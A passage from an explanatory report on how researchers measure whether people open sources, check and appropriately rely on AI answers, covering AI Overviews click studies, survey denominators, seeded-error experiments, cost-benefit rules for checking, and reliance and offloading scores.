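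The experiment gives a reason to think that people click less because a summary is in the way, which leaves them better off than if they no longer knew how to open and use the pages. When the extension hid the overviews, people opened pages about as often as on searches that had never triggered one. Google had been showing overviews for well over a year by then, yet people went back to the results without any instruction, and mostly without noticing. In the podcast episode *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal and Sen told Seufert that they swapped the two groups after two weeks and got consistent results.

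The participants all searched often on a desktop computer, though, and opening a page from a ranked list is one of the easier ways to reach a source. Most of the extra clicks went to results near the top, so their choice of sources still depended on Google's ranking.

People don't need to click through on many searches. Even without overviews, more than half of the affected searches in the experiment ended without a click, and someone who wants to know when a shop closes gains little from opening a second page.

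The satisfaction scores are also inconclusive. Radsch (2026) argues in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that they undermine Google's main defence of the summaries, and that regulators in the EU, the UK and Brazil now have the evidence they lacked. Agarwal was more cautious in the interview with Seufert, and said that a survey after two weeks could miss a small gain in convenience. The scores also don't measure whether people's answers were right, since a user might well have been pleased with a confident but wrong summary.

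Ouyang and Narechania's small user study looked at whether people use the references. They asked 12 undergraduates to read answers from all nine systems and judge how accurate they were, without mentioning references. The students clicked on references or hovered over them less than 25% of the time on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. Because the students had been asked to judge accuracy, their neglect of the references is more worrying than not clicking in everyday search. But the sample was small, and some students may already have known the answers to questions such as why leaves change colour.

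A measure of how often people open the original sources should separate questions by how much depends on the answer, because a low rate is harmless for shop hours but deserves a closer look for drug doses. Tests of checking cover whether people who open a source then notice an error.

### Four per cent of whom?

Researchers have less access to what people do inside chatbots, so they often rely on surveys. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its yearly *Digital News Report*, reports how often people say they click through to the original news source. Across 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often did so from AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media.

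The survey figures are shares of all respondents, including people who never use the service in question. Only 9% of respondents in those markets used chatbots for news, and 4% said they regularly clicked through to the sources, which is about 44% of users. Because both survey figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 53%. A reader who takes the 4% as a share of users will wrongly conclude that almost none of them regularly look at the source.

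The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* makes this mistake easy to make. Its list of key points reports in one sentence that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news and only 4% regularly click through. The article gives the correct base further down, but still concludes that although people could check sources, "they don't".

The choice of denominator also affects trends. In the table, the first row uses the survey's figures and the other two are invented.

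| Situation | Chatbot news users per 1,000 people | Users who regularly click through | Share of all people | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 survey | 90 | 40 | 4% | 44% |
| Use doubles, habits stay the same | 180 | 80 | 8% | 44% |
| Use doubles, half as many users click | 180 | 40 | 4% | 22% |

The share of all people doubles in the second row although nobody has become more careful, and it stays the same in the third although users have become much less careful. An indicator of independence should therefore use the share of users and also report the number of users. The comparison with search engines has the same weakness. Far more people use search engines for news, so the 19% does not show that someone who searches is more likely to click than someone who asks a chatbot.

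The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember or give the answer that sounds best, so the 44% probably reflects what users think they do. Users' reasons for clicking are more encouraging. Chatbot users were more likely than search users to click to verify the news or find out about its source, though less likely to click for more detail (51% against 59%).

Different denominators also complicate comparisons between studies of Google. In an article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside AI Overviews attracted about 8% of all clicks, which Sen told Seufert was higher than Pew's figure. Pew's figure of 1% is a share of visits, though, and in most visits people clicked on nothing. Pew found that people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits with a summary and on a summary link in 1%, so summary links got about one in nine of those clicks. If Agarwal and Sen counted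 only searches with an overview, the two studies nearly agree.

Researchers could answer more of these questions with Google's records. Under an order from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, Google now gives publishers click data for its AI search features, as Digiday's *The anatomy of publishers' Google AI click-data dilemma* reports. The data still lack search terms and link positions, so publishers cannot tell what people who didn't click were looking for, such as a recipe or a drug warning.

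### A source-tracing task

A test is needed to learn whether people would find a source if the AI gave them no link, because records of ordinary browsing cannot show this. Sundin mentions SIFT, a method of judging information whose steps are to stop, investigate, find and trace. A source-tracing task scores people on the tracing step. The tester gives them a claim from an AI answer, without its links, and asks them to find where it came from within a set time, perhaps ten minutes.

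Suppose a test asks people to find the source of the claim that ibuprofen can weaken the effect of some blood pressure tablets. They would earn two points for finding the study that showed this, one for finding a health service page that repeats it, and none for finding neither. For the general public, one point could count as success, because someone with a sore knee needs a trustworthy leaflet more than a journal article. A nurse or a health journalist should be able to reach the study.

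The set of claims needs some traps. In a set of twelve, eight might have a primary source that anyone can read, two might have a source that contradicts them, and two might be invented by a chatbot. For the invented claims, the right answer is that a reasonable search found no source. Without these traps, people who accept the first page containing the right words would score as well as people who read it.

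Average search time can be misleading if it leaves out people who never found the source. Nine out of ten people in one group might find it, in six minutes on average, while only four out of ten in another group do, in three minutes. The weaker group would then look twice as fast. It is better to report the share of people who have found the source after two, five and ten minutes, counting those who failed in the total.

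Each person should trace half the claims to their original sources with their usual AI tools and half without them, in random order. For the half without AI, they should still have search engines, library catalogues and a telephone. Someone who traces five out of six claims with AI and one out of six without it depends on the AI for this task. Someone who fails both ways may never have had the skill, so the test also needs a comparison group of similar people who don't use AI.

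Agarwal and Sen's extension shows that testers can hide a search engine's AI summaries without people noticing. The hiding failed in the Pennsylvania and Northeastern experiment, though, so testers should check every day that it still works. Some participants whom Agarwal and Sen sent to AI Mode installed other extensions that forced Google back to plain web results. This interfered with the experiment, but it showed that they knew how to get around an AI intermediary.

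### When the source is closed or gone

A person may identify the newspaper article behind a claim but be unable to read it without a subscription. The tester should record separately whether she found the article and whether she could open it. Marking the test as failed would penalize her for the paywall, while marking it as passed would hide the fact that she can't check the claim. Sen told Seufert that about 20 major outlets have signed licensing deals with Google, so AI answers may come to draw on articles that many people reading those answers cannot open.

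Sources can also disappear. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites The Planet D, a travel blog that closed after AI Overviews arrived and its traffic fell by 90%. The music site Stereogum blames the summaries for a 70% drop in its advertising revenue. These cases are weak evidence about the cause, since websites lose visitors for many reasons and the owners may not know which one mattered.

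Wikipedia allows a better estimate. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured how far visits from search engines to English Wikipedia fell after Google introduced the summaries. As the method improved, the estimated loss shrank from about 15% in early versions to about 5%, or roughly 100 million visits a month, in the September revision, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. The newer figure comes from comparing English articles with the same articles in German and French, whose readers mostly lived where Google had not yet introduced the summaries. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and Wikipedia's data do not separate Google from other search engines.

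Fewer clicks can therefore matter even if no user has lost the ability to open a source. If enough people skip a page, its publisher may stop producing it, and then even a careful person like Marta has nothing to check against.

Closures would also lower scores on a source-tracing task, making people look less capable than they are. Comparing their scores with those of the librarian in the first row of the table of indicators can correct for this. Suppose the librarian traces 95% of the claims and ordinary users trace 57%, and a year later the librarian traces 80% and users 48%. The users' score fell nine points, but in both years they traced 60% as many claims as the librarian, so the fall came from the sources and not from the users' skill.

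## Testing whether people check what AI tells them

People who could trace an AI answer to its source may never try, or may open the right page and not notice that it contradicts the answer. Researchers can study checking with three methods, each with its own bias: asking people whether they check, recording the pages they open, or running a *seeded-error test*, in which some of the AI's answers are deliberately wrong.

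### What people say about checking

Surveys differ widely on how often people say they check AI output. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) asked US adults in May 2025 to describe in their own words whether they check AI results. About 75% of the 890 usable replies described checking at least sometimes, and 13% said "always". *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, also in May 2025, and gave them a list of seven steps, such as looking for more information online or asking a friend. In that survey, 94.7% said they checked some of the time, 3.9% never did, and 1.4% always did.

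The samples differed, but the wording probably explains much of the gap in "always" answers. Someone who writes "I always check" claims one habit, whereas the 14 may have claimed to take all seven steps every time.

Other surveys widen the range of estimates. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites an EY survey in which fewer than one in three users verified AI content, and one by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted AI output without checking it. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), only 8.5% of participants said they rarely verified anything. *Alignment Debt* (2025) counts anyone who reports cross-checking with any external source as a verifier, regardless of how often they do it. People may also overstate how much they check to seem careful, so these figures are poor measures of actual checking.

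Surveys are better at showing why people do or don't check. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents checked work they would send to clients. Others skipped checks because they used AI to save time, or because they had checked at first and then come to trust it. About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this habit fails when an answer contains only errors that are hard to spot.

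### An experiment that recorded what people opened

Browsing records don't depend on people's memory or their wish to look careful, but they miss offline checks, such as a phone call to a pharmacist, and count pages that nobody read. Records of everyday use also don't show which AI answers were wrong. To address this, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, combined browsing records with seeded errors and afterwards asked participants how they decided whether to trust the answers.

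The 199 participants, recruited through Prolific, answered six multiple-choice factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. A chatbot built on GPT-4.1 displayed its answer beside each question. Every participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, with the wrong ones assigned to questions at random. Participants could write to the chatbot, press a button that opened Google results without an AI summary, or go anywhere else on the web. A browser extension recorded the address of each page they visited.

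Of the 199 participants, 82 opened web pages other than chatbots and AI summaries on all six questions, 63 opened none, and 54 opened them on some questions but not others. In the researchers' statistical model, whether someone opened a page varied enormously from person to person and hardly at all from question to question. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open a page. People were somewhat more likely to open one when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but whether its answer was wrong made no detectable difference.

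In their written answers, 33 participants said they always checked, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, and 51 didn't mention checking. But only 54 opened web pages for some questions and not others. The people who said they checked selectively weren't necessarily being dishonest, since someone who checks "when it matters" could reasonably have treated six similar quiz questions alike.

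The chatbot had linked to only 1% of the ordinary pages that participants opened. An indicator based on clicks on AI references, like the one Ouyang and Narechania used, would therefore have recorded almost no checking in a group where more than two-thirds of people opened at least one web page.

The figures of 82 and 63 don't apply to the general public. The search button made checking unusually easy. A chatbot that is wrong half the time may also make people more suspicious, although participants were no more likely to open web pages late in the test than early on. Most people who began the survey quit when they learned they would have to install the extension. The researchers also removed anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. This sensibly guards against people who click through for the money, but it may also have removed some of the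 most trusting users.

### Why opening web pages did not make people more accurate

Participants who opened more web pages did no better on the questions. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the chatbot's answer, which came first, and treated a single page agreeing with it as enough confirmation.

The choice of questions may matter more. The researchers planned to use questions from a public collection that chatbots had answered badly, but newer models could answer most of them. They kept one and wrote five others on subjects where sources conflict. For the chatbot's wrong answer, they chose the most common misleading answer in the search results, so participants who searched were likely to find support for the error. For example, the chatbot claimed that Venezuela came second for plant diversity. The correct answer is Colombia, but someone who doubted the claim could find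 a Wikipedia page that ranks Venezuela higher.

Such questions show that searching can fail when the web itself is misleading. They are a poor guide to how well searching works for questions about a drug dose or a planning deadline, where an authoritative page exists and usually gives the answer.

Participants who consulted other AI systems were more accurate, but this is weak evidence that a second AI helps. People who generally consulted more AI sources scored higher, but the same person did no better on questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual. If the second AI had been supplying the right answers, accuracy should have risen on those questions too, though this comparison is limited because many participants never used another AI. More skilled or experienced people may both consult more AI sources and score higher. The advantage was also statistically significant only on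 questions that the first chatbot had answered correctly. Yazan and colleagues recommend other AI tools as an alternative way to verify answers, but their data show at most that a second AI helped people accept answers that were already right.

Other results also separate checking from getting the answer right. The half of participants whose chatbot used emojis and enthusiastic language were as likely to check as the others, but they agreed more often with its wrong answers. People who knew more about AI terms such as "hallucination" were better at rejecting wrong answers, although they didn't check more.

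### When a check is worth its cost

A high checking rate would be a bad goal even if every check worked. People use AI largely to save effort, and one of Kelley and colleagues' respondents complained that having to check the results "seems to defeat the purpose of AI". Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of the statements in information-seeking conversations with AI contain a claim worth checking, far more than anybody could look up.

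A simple rule can show which checks are worth making. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss if the error stands, and *c* the cost of the check in time and trouble. Someone who doesn't check can expect to lose p × L. Someone who checks pays c, and still suffers the loss when the answer is wrong and the check misses it, so she can expect to lose c + p × (1 − d) × L. The second amount is smaller when

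p × d × L > c

Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's answers on a subject are wrong, a quick search catches 80% of the errors, and the search takes £1 worth of time. If an error would cost the user £100, searching saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × £100 = £4, so the user should check. If an error would cost £10, searching saves an average of only £0.40, so the user should skip it. Checking breaks even when an error would cost £25.

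Researchers have used similar rules for machines. *PA-User* (2026) simulates a user who accepts, verifies or discards each item according to trust, the stakes and a limited budget of effort. The simple rule leaves out this budget, which matters because a check made now may leave too little effort for a more important one later.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves that, for AI agents that can decline to act, checking is worthwhile only if the result could change what they do. At low stakes they would act anyway, and at very high stakes they might refuse even after an imperfect check had confirmed the information. Similarly, a patient who has decided not to mix two drugs whatever the leaflet says gains nothing by reading it, unless avoiding the combination has drawbacks of its own.

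The hardest number to know is p. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) assumes that users may see an AI system's general test scores but can't see how reliable it is on the question in front of them. Yazan and colleagues' participants were not good at guessing this. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were better at rejecting its wrong answers, but they also rejected right ones and were slightly less accurate overall.

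People can estimate p for a subject by checking a few answers even when the stakes are low, as Marta did with her forms and deadlines. The rule may not justify checking a single answer with £10 at stake, but checking twenty would help her judge the next thousand.

### Selective checking

The rule suggests a better measure than the overall checking rate. *Selective checking* is the checking rate on answers that are wrong or high-stakes, minus the rate on the rest. The table shows four invented people who each receive 100 answers, 20 of them wrong or high-stakes.

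| Person | Checks on the 20 | Checks on the other 80 | Selective checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything | 20 (100%) | 80 (100%) | 0 points |
| Checks nothing | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 points |
| Checks what matters or looks odd | 15 (75%) | 8 (10%) | 65 points |
| Checks what is easy to look up | 2 (10%) | 24 (30%) | −20 points |

The people in the first two rows get the same score for opposite reasons, so a report should give both rates as well as the difference. By this measure, at least 145 of Yazan and colleagues' 199 participants scored zero for opening web pages, because they opened them either every time or never.

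That result is a little unfair to the participants. The researchers chose wrong answers that looked right, and participants had at most ten pence at stake on any question. A tester should calculate the difference separately for wrong answers and for high-stakes answers, because people often can't tell that an answer is wrong but can usually tell that it matters. To measure the difference for high-stakes answers, the test needs real differences in stakes, such as a £5 bonus on some questions and 10p on others.

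### Aids that prompt people to check

If people can't tell which answers are doubtful, the interface might help by displaying the AI's uncertainty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of doing this. When the display rated the answer as a whole, participants reported searching the internet for 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. When it rated each relation stated in the answer, the figures were 34% and 16%, a selective-checking score of 18 points. Participants with this display also clicked links more often when the answer was wrong (20% against 12%). There was no significant difference in checking between right and wrong answers when participants saw no display or one that rated the answer word by word.

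Warren and colleagues ran a larger experiment in June 2025, with less encouraging results. Some of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes a chatbot. Each of 5,151 US adults saw a screenshot of one conversation, about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, source icons with a sentence about how far the sources agreed, or no indicator at all.

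Participants rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 on a five-point scale and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. The gap between right and wrong answers was also about 0.15 points. One of the wrong answers gave a starting dose five times too high. The researchers assigned the confidence labels at random, so an uninformative label affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did. Once they revealed whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust.

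Warren and colleagues showed participants screenshots and measured their impressions, so their experiment can't show whether the indicators would have led people to check. In their interviews with eight AI users, some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to be the proportion of the answer that matched the source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so she didn't need to. A label read this way could reduce checking of the answers where a confident error would do the most harm.

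People seem to prefer advice to warnings. Kelley and colleagues' respondents liked reminders to check results and disliked statements that AI makes mistakes, which most of them already knew. Some wanted to know how to check. But people who like a reminder may not act on it.

People can also let a tool do the checking for them. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), people examined data-driven articles with an automatic checker and manual tools. Most often, they let the AI make a first assessment and made the final decision themselves. Participants who were skilled with data used the AI as little as possible, while less skilled participants were more willing to let it do the whole check. The people who relied most on the automatic checker were therefore the least equipped to notice if it failed.

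### When a second AI counts as a check

Many users will find it easiest to check one chatbot with another. According to *Odds Law* (2026), if the second chatbot's errors are independent of the first's, its approval multiplies the odds that the answer is right by the share of right answers it accepts divided by the share of wrong answers it accepts.

Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1, and a second AI accepts 90% of its right answers and only 20% of its wrong ones. The second AI's approval multiplies the odds by 4.5, raising the chance that an answer is right to about 98.8%. But if the two systems share most of their mistakes, the second might accept 80% of the wrong answers. Its approval would then raise the chance only to about 95.5%, though users would see the same agreement in both cases.

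A second AI can still be worth consulting because it costs so little. The table shows the average gain after subtracting the cost of the check, using the earlier error rate of 5% and an invented cost of 10p.

| Check | Errors caught | Cost | Gain when an error costs £10 | Gain when an error costs £100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for an authoritative page | 80% | £1.00 | −£0.60 | £3.00 |
| Second AI with independent errors | 80% | £0.10 | £0.30 | £3.90 |
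| Second AI that shares most errors | 20% | £0.10 | £0.00 | £0.90 |

If the two AIs share most of their errors, the second at best breaks even as a check on small matters and is a poor substitute for the authoritative page when £100 is at stake. A tester can find out which row applies by giving the second AI mistakes the first one has made, because its score on a general set of errors could be far too high.

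Checking an AI's answer with a different company's model doesn't guarantee an independent check. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), AI verifiers judged whether an AI assistant's answer followed from a search tool's output. When the verifiers saw the same incomplete output as the assistant, they often approved claims that they rejected after seeing the full version. Similarly, two chatbots that read the same mistaken web page can agree on the same error. Counting people's information channels can also overstate their independence if the sources are correlated.

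A second AI may also check the wrong claim. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a project that translated 26 textbooks into the formal language of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Lean could confirm that a proof was valid, but not that it proved what the textbook said. Other AI systems did most of the checking that the translations meant the same as the originals, and many of the translated statements turned out to be incorrect.

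Ordinary questions have the same problem. Yazan and colleagues asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. Estonia gave internet access a legal basis in 2000, but France was the first to recognise it officially as a basic right, in 2009. If a second chatbot confirms the Estonian date, that date is correct for the legal basis but doesn't answer the question.

A second AI therefore counts as verification only to the extent that it uses other evidence, tends to make different mistakes, and answers the user's exact question. Asking the same chatbot again doesn't reliably meet any of these conditions, yet the participants who trusted chatbots most were more likely to write to the experiment's chatbot and less likely to open other sources.

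### When the AI is more accurate than the pages

As models improve, p falls and fewer checks are worth making. If the error rate in the worked example fell from 5% to 1%, the break-even loss would rise from £25 to £125. A user could then sensibly check less often, but a monitor who looked only at the checking rate would wrongly record a loss of independence.

The simple rule also assumes that a check never does harm, but a mistaken page can talk someone out of a correct answer. Yazan and colleagues cite experiments in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true. Let *f* be the chance that a check leads someone to abandon a right answer, and suppose that doing so costs as much as accepting a wrong one. A check is then worth making when

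p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × L

With f at 2% and a loss of £100, the check in the worked example is still worth making, since it saves £4 and costs £1 plus £1.90 in expected harm from bad pages. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, the check saves £0.80 and costs £1 plus £1.98. Raising the stakes doesn't help, because the harm from bad pages grows along with the benefit. At that error rate, someone who looks up an ordinary web page and believes it whenever it disagrees with the AI would do better not to look.

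She can avoid most of this harm by looking further when the AI and a quick search disagree. The official notice or the drug leaflet is a much better check than the first search result, and consulting it only after a disagreement limits the extra work. People may not always be better than automatic checkers. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, the automatic checker was right on 44 of 45 verdicts and the participants on 42, although a difference of two verdicts is too small to rank them.

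A chatbot with an average error rate of 1% could still often be wrong on a particular subject. Somebody has to keep testing for such subjects, and ordinary browsing records won't help much, because at that rate a researcher would need about 2,000 answers to find 20 mistakes. Seeding errors gives the tester as many mistakes as the test requires, but the tests have to be updated as facts change. Shortly after Yazan and colleagues finished collecting data, Guyana overtook Suriname as the country with the most forest per person, and one of their correct answers became wrong.

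## Scoring whether people follow AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong

People can check an answer and still end up wrong, as Yazan and colleagues' participants often did, so testers can also score the decisions by counting how often people follow the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

### Answering before and after the AI

In the standard test, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how well people judge when to rely on AI, 20 of which used this procedure. Without the first answer, a tester can't tell whether the AI changed the person's mind. Someone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer may have given up a right one or made the same mistake alone.

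When the answers are numbers, researchers often calculate the *weight of advice*:

(final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

Suppose a clerk guesses that a building plan drew 40 objections, the AI's estimate is 60, and she settles on 55. She has moved 15 of the 20 objections between her guess and the AI's estimate, so the weight she gave that estimate is 0.75. Ignoring the AI would give 0, and adopting its number would give 1.

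The weight measures how much the AI influenced the clerk, whether or not that improved her estimate. If there were really 60 objections, she should have moved further, and if there were 38, she should have stayed where she was. Different habits can also produce the same average. Someone who copies the AI half the time and ignores it the other half averages 0.5, as does someone who always moves halfway to the AI's answer.

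### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two scores for cases where the person and the AI initially disagree and one of them is right. Both scores take account of which one was right.

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those in which she was wrong and the AI was right.
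- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person keeps her answer, out of those in which she was right and the AI was wrong.

Nadia, an invented test-taker, answers 100 questions.

| Nadia's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | What Nadia does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Keeps her answer | 50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
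| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches in 24 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer in 4 | 4 |

Her relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 0.80, and her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. She gets 78 questions right with the AI, compared with 60 on her own.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the 60 cases in which the person's first answer matches the AI's, because it is impossible to tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. Including them can make a person look better or worse than she is. Nadia needed the AI's help in 30 of the 80 cases where it was right, and she rejected its advice in 6 of those 30, which is under-reliance of 20%. Counting all 80 cases would lower that to 7.5%. She also ended up wrong in 16 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, but she would have made 10 of those mistakes without it.

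To try out the scores, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, with advice from a text classifier. The classifier was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on only half of them, which gave them plenty of errors to study. Half the participants also saw highlighting on the words that most influenced the classifier.

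The highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.59% to 38.87%, a borderline statistically significant increase. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.87% to 69.45%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Schemmer and colleagues concluded that the highlighting reduced under-reliance, and that people without it were already good at resisting wrong advice.

The second conclusion is doubtful. A relative self-reliance of about 72% means that, without highlighting, people switched to the AI's answer in about 28% of the cases where they had been right. They switched in about 30% of the cases where they had been wrong, so they mostly kept their first answer whether or not the AI was right. With highlighting, the rates were about 31% and 39%, so there was some sign that people could tell right advice from wrong. The gap between the two rates is a useful summary because it is zero both for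 people who always switch and for people who never do.

More reliance on good advice often comes with more reliance on bad advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that interfaces that force people to stop and think can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

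*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with explanations in ordinary language, had a similar result. Explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

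### Why accuracy alone rewards obedience

Nadia got 78 answers right, two fewer than if she had copied the AI every time, so a supervisor who looked only at accuracy would tell her to always follow the AI instead of using her own judgment.

The table compares her with two other invented people, Owen and Ruth, who also get 60 questions right on their own. Owen never gives up a right answer but is slow to accept corrections, and Ruth always adopts the AI's answer. The last three columns show how many of 100 questions each person would get right with AIs of different quality if their two scores stayed the same. In those columns, the AI is wrong on 2, 10 and 30 of the questions the person got right alone.

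| Person | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | AI right in 95 | AI right in 80 | AI right in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 0.80 | 0.40 | 88 | 78 | 58 |
| Owen | 0.60 | 1.00 | 82 | 78 | 72 |
| Ruth | 1.00 | 0.00 | 95 | 80 | 50 |

With an AI that is right 80% of the time, Ruth looks best and the other two look the same. If the company replaces the model with a much worse one, or the questions move to a subject it handles badly, Ruth does worse than she would have done alone, while Owen still gains from the AI.

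With a very good AI, Owen gets 13 fewer right answers than Ruth because of his caution. Even someone with perfect judgement would get only two more right than she does. As AI improves, accuracy therefore becomes a weaker reason for people to keep judging for themselves.

Sometimes people shouldn't try to judge case by case whether an AI is right. Schemmer and colleagues cite the view that always relying on automation is appropriate when it is right 99% of the time and the person is right 50% of the time. They add that if an AI's errors follow no pattern, nobody can pick them out, so people do best to follow either the AI or their own judgment, whichever is better on average. Like Colin's trust in his chatbot, Ruth's obedience could be warranted if somebody regularly tested the AI for her.

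Self-reliance becomes harder to measure as the AI improves. If the AI is wrong in only two of the cases that a person got right on her own, her relative self-reliance can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Testers can solve this by deliberately adding errors to the AI's advice, but they should report the results separately from her accuracy with the real system.

### Trusting too much or trusting the wrong answers

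Nadia and Owen give the same number of correct answers when they use the AI that is right 80% of the time, but they need different help. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to tell their problems apart. It starts with the *reliance level*, which is how often a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. Nadia's is 75%, because she chooses the AI's answer in 30 of 40 disagreements (24 rightly and 6 wrongly). Owen's is 45%, or 18 of 40.

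They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the same two answers. The calculation has four steps.

1. The baseline is the score from always following the better of the two, which here is the AI, with 80.
2. The benchmark is the score from choosing as well as the available information allows. If that information always showed who was right, it would be 90, because both are wrong in the other 10 cases.
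3. The next figure is the best score that anyone could reach with this person's reliance level. At Nadia's level it is 90, because the AI was right in exactly 30 of the 40 disagreements. At Owen's it is 78.
4. The benchmark minus that figure is the *reliance loss*, the cost of following the AI too often or too rarely. That figure minus the person's actual score is the *discrimination loss*, the cost of following it in the wrong cases.

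Nadia loses 12 answers because she discriminates poorly between the AI's right and wrong advice, and none because of how often she follows it. Owen also loses 12, all because he follows the AI too rarely. Ruth loses 10 because she follows it too often. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the distance between baseline and benchmark, which is 10 here, so Nadia's discrimination loss is 1.2.

Telling Owen how accurate the AI is might be enough to help him. Nadia already follows it about as often as she should, so she needs help recognising which answers are wrong. Guo and colleagues admit that in practice a remedy for one loss will probably affect the other.

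The method also accounts for how much each choice matters. If a person and an AI are almost equally likely to be right, choosing the less reliable one lowers expected accuracy only slightly, so a simple count of errors would exaggerate the problem.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments to show what the method adds. In one, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' opinions. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI do better together.

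Another study used multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test. Its researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on.

The third experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss, but a slightly higher discrimination loss, than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start. Asking for a first answer therefore seems to change the behaviour the test measures, and could make people look less prone to over-reliance than they are when they go straight to a chatbot.

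These reanalyses show that the method can change the diagnosis, but not that a low discrimination loss predicts how well people do later or in other settings. The benchmark is also hard to determine, because real cases may contain no clue about whether the person or the AI is right. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper estimate, which treats each case as if its outcome could have been known, and a lower estimate, which groups similar cases together.

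### How much of the work people hand over

All these scores assume that the AI gives one answer, which the person accepts or rejects. Someone who spends an afternoon writing a program with a chatbot makes hundreds of smaller choices. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, estimate how much of such work the person handed over:

(m − n) / m

Here *n* is the number of steps the person took with the AI, and *m* is the estimated number they would have needed without it. Suppose Colin writes a letter about a planning deadline in five steps, one of which is asking the chatbot for the deadline. Finding the deadline himself would have taken six steps instead of one, so the letter would have taken ten, and his score is (10 − 5)/10, or 0.5.

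Padmakumar and colleagues record keystrokes and screenshots, then use a language model to divide the recording into steps and simulate how an average person would have done the AI-assisted steps alone. Human judges rated more than 85% of a sample of the simulated steps as plausible. When the researchers removed 20% of the AI-assisted steps from the recordings, the average score fell by 12.9%.

The main test used 40 experienced freelance developers, who each built a small web application with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research shows that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, so a valid measure should give the one-hour group higher scores. That group did score higher, at 0.451 against 0.308. The share of its code that came from AI was also higher (0.152 against 0.052), but that difference was not statistically significant. The developers'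 ratings of their mental effort barely differed between the groups.

The two groups averaged almost the same number of AI-assisted steps, 17 in the hurried group and 18 in the other. The developers with four hours took more steps on their own (157 against 132), so their lower scores may partly reflect extra work rather than less use of AI.

Padmakumar and colleagues also asked the developers ten questions about how their own programs worked. Developers with higher offloading scores tended to give slightly worse answers (correlation −0.145). The correlation strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers excluded a cluster of 11 developers who had offloaded a lot and still understood their programs well. They identified this cluster after seeing the results, so the stronger figure is a reason for another study but not yet good evidence that offloading reduces understanding. Five of the 11 had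 used AI to build features they did not know how to write themselves, and the researchers suggest that they were learning from it.

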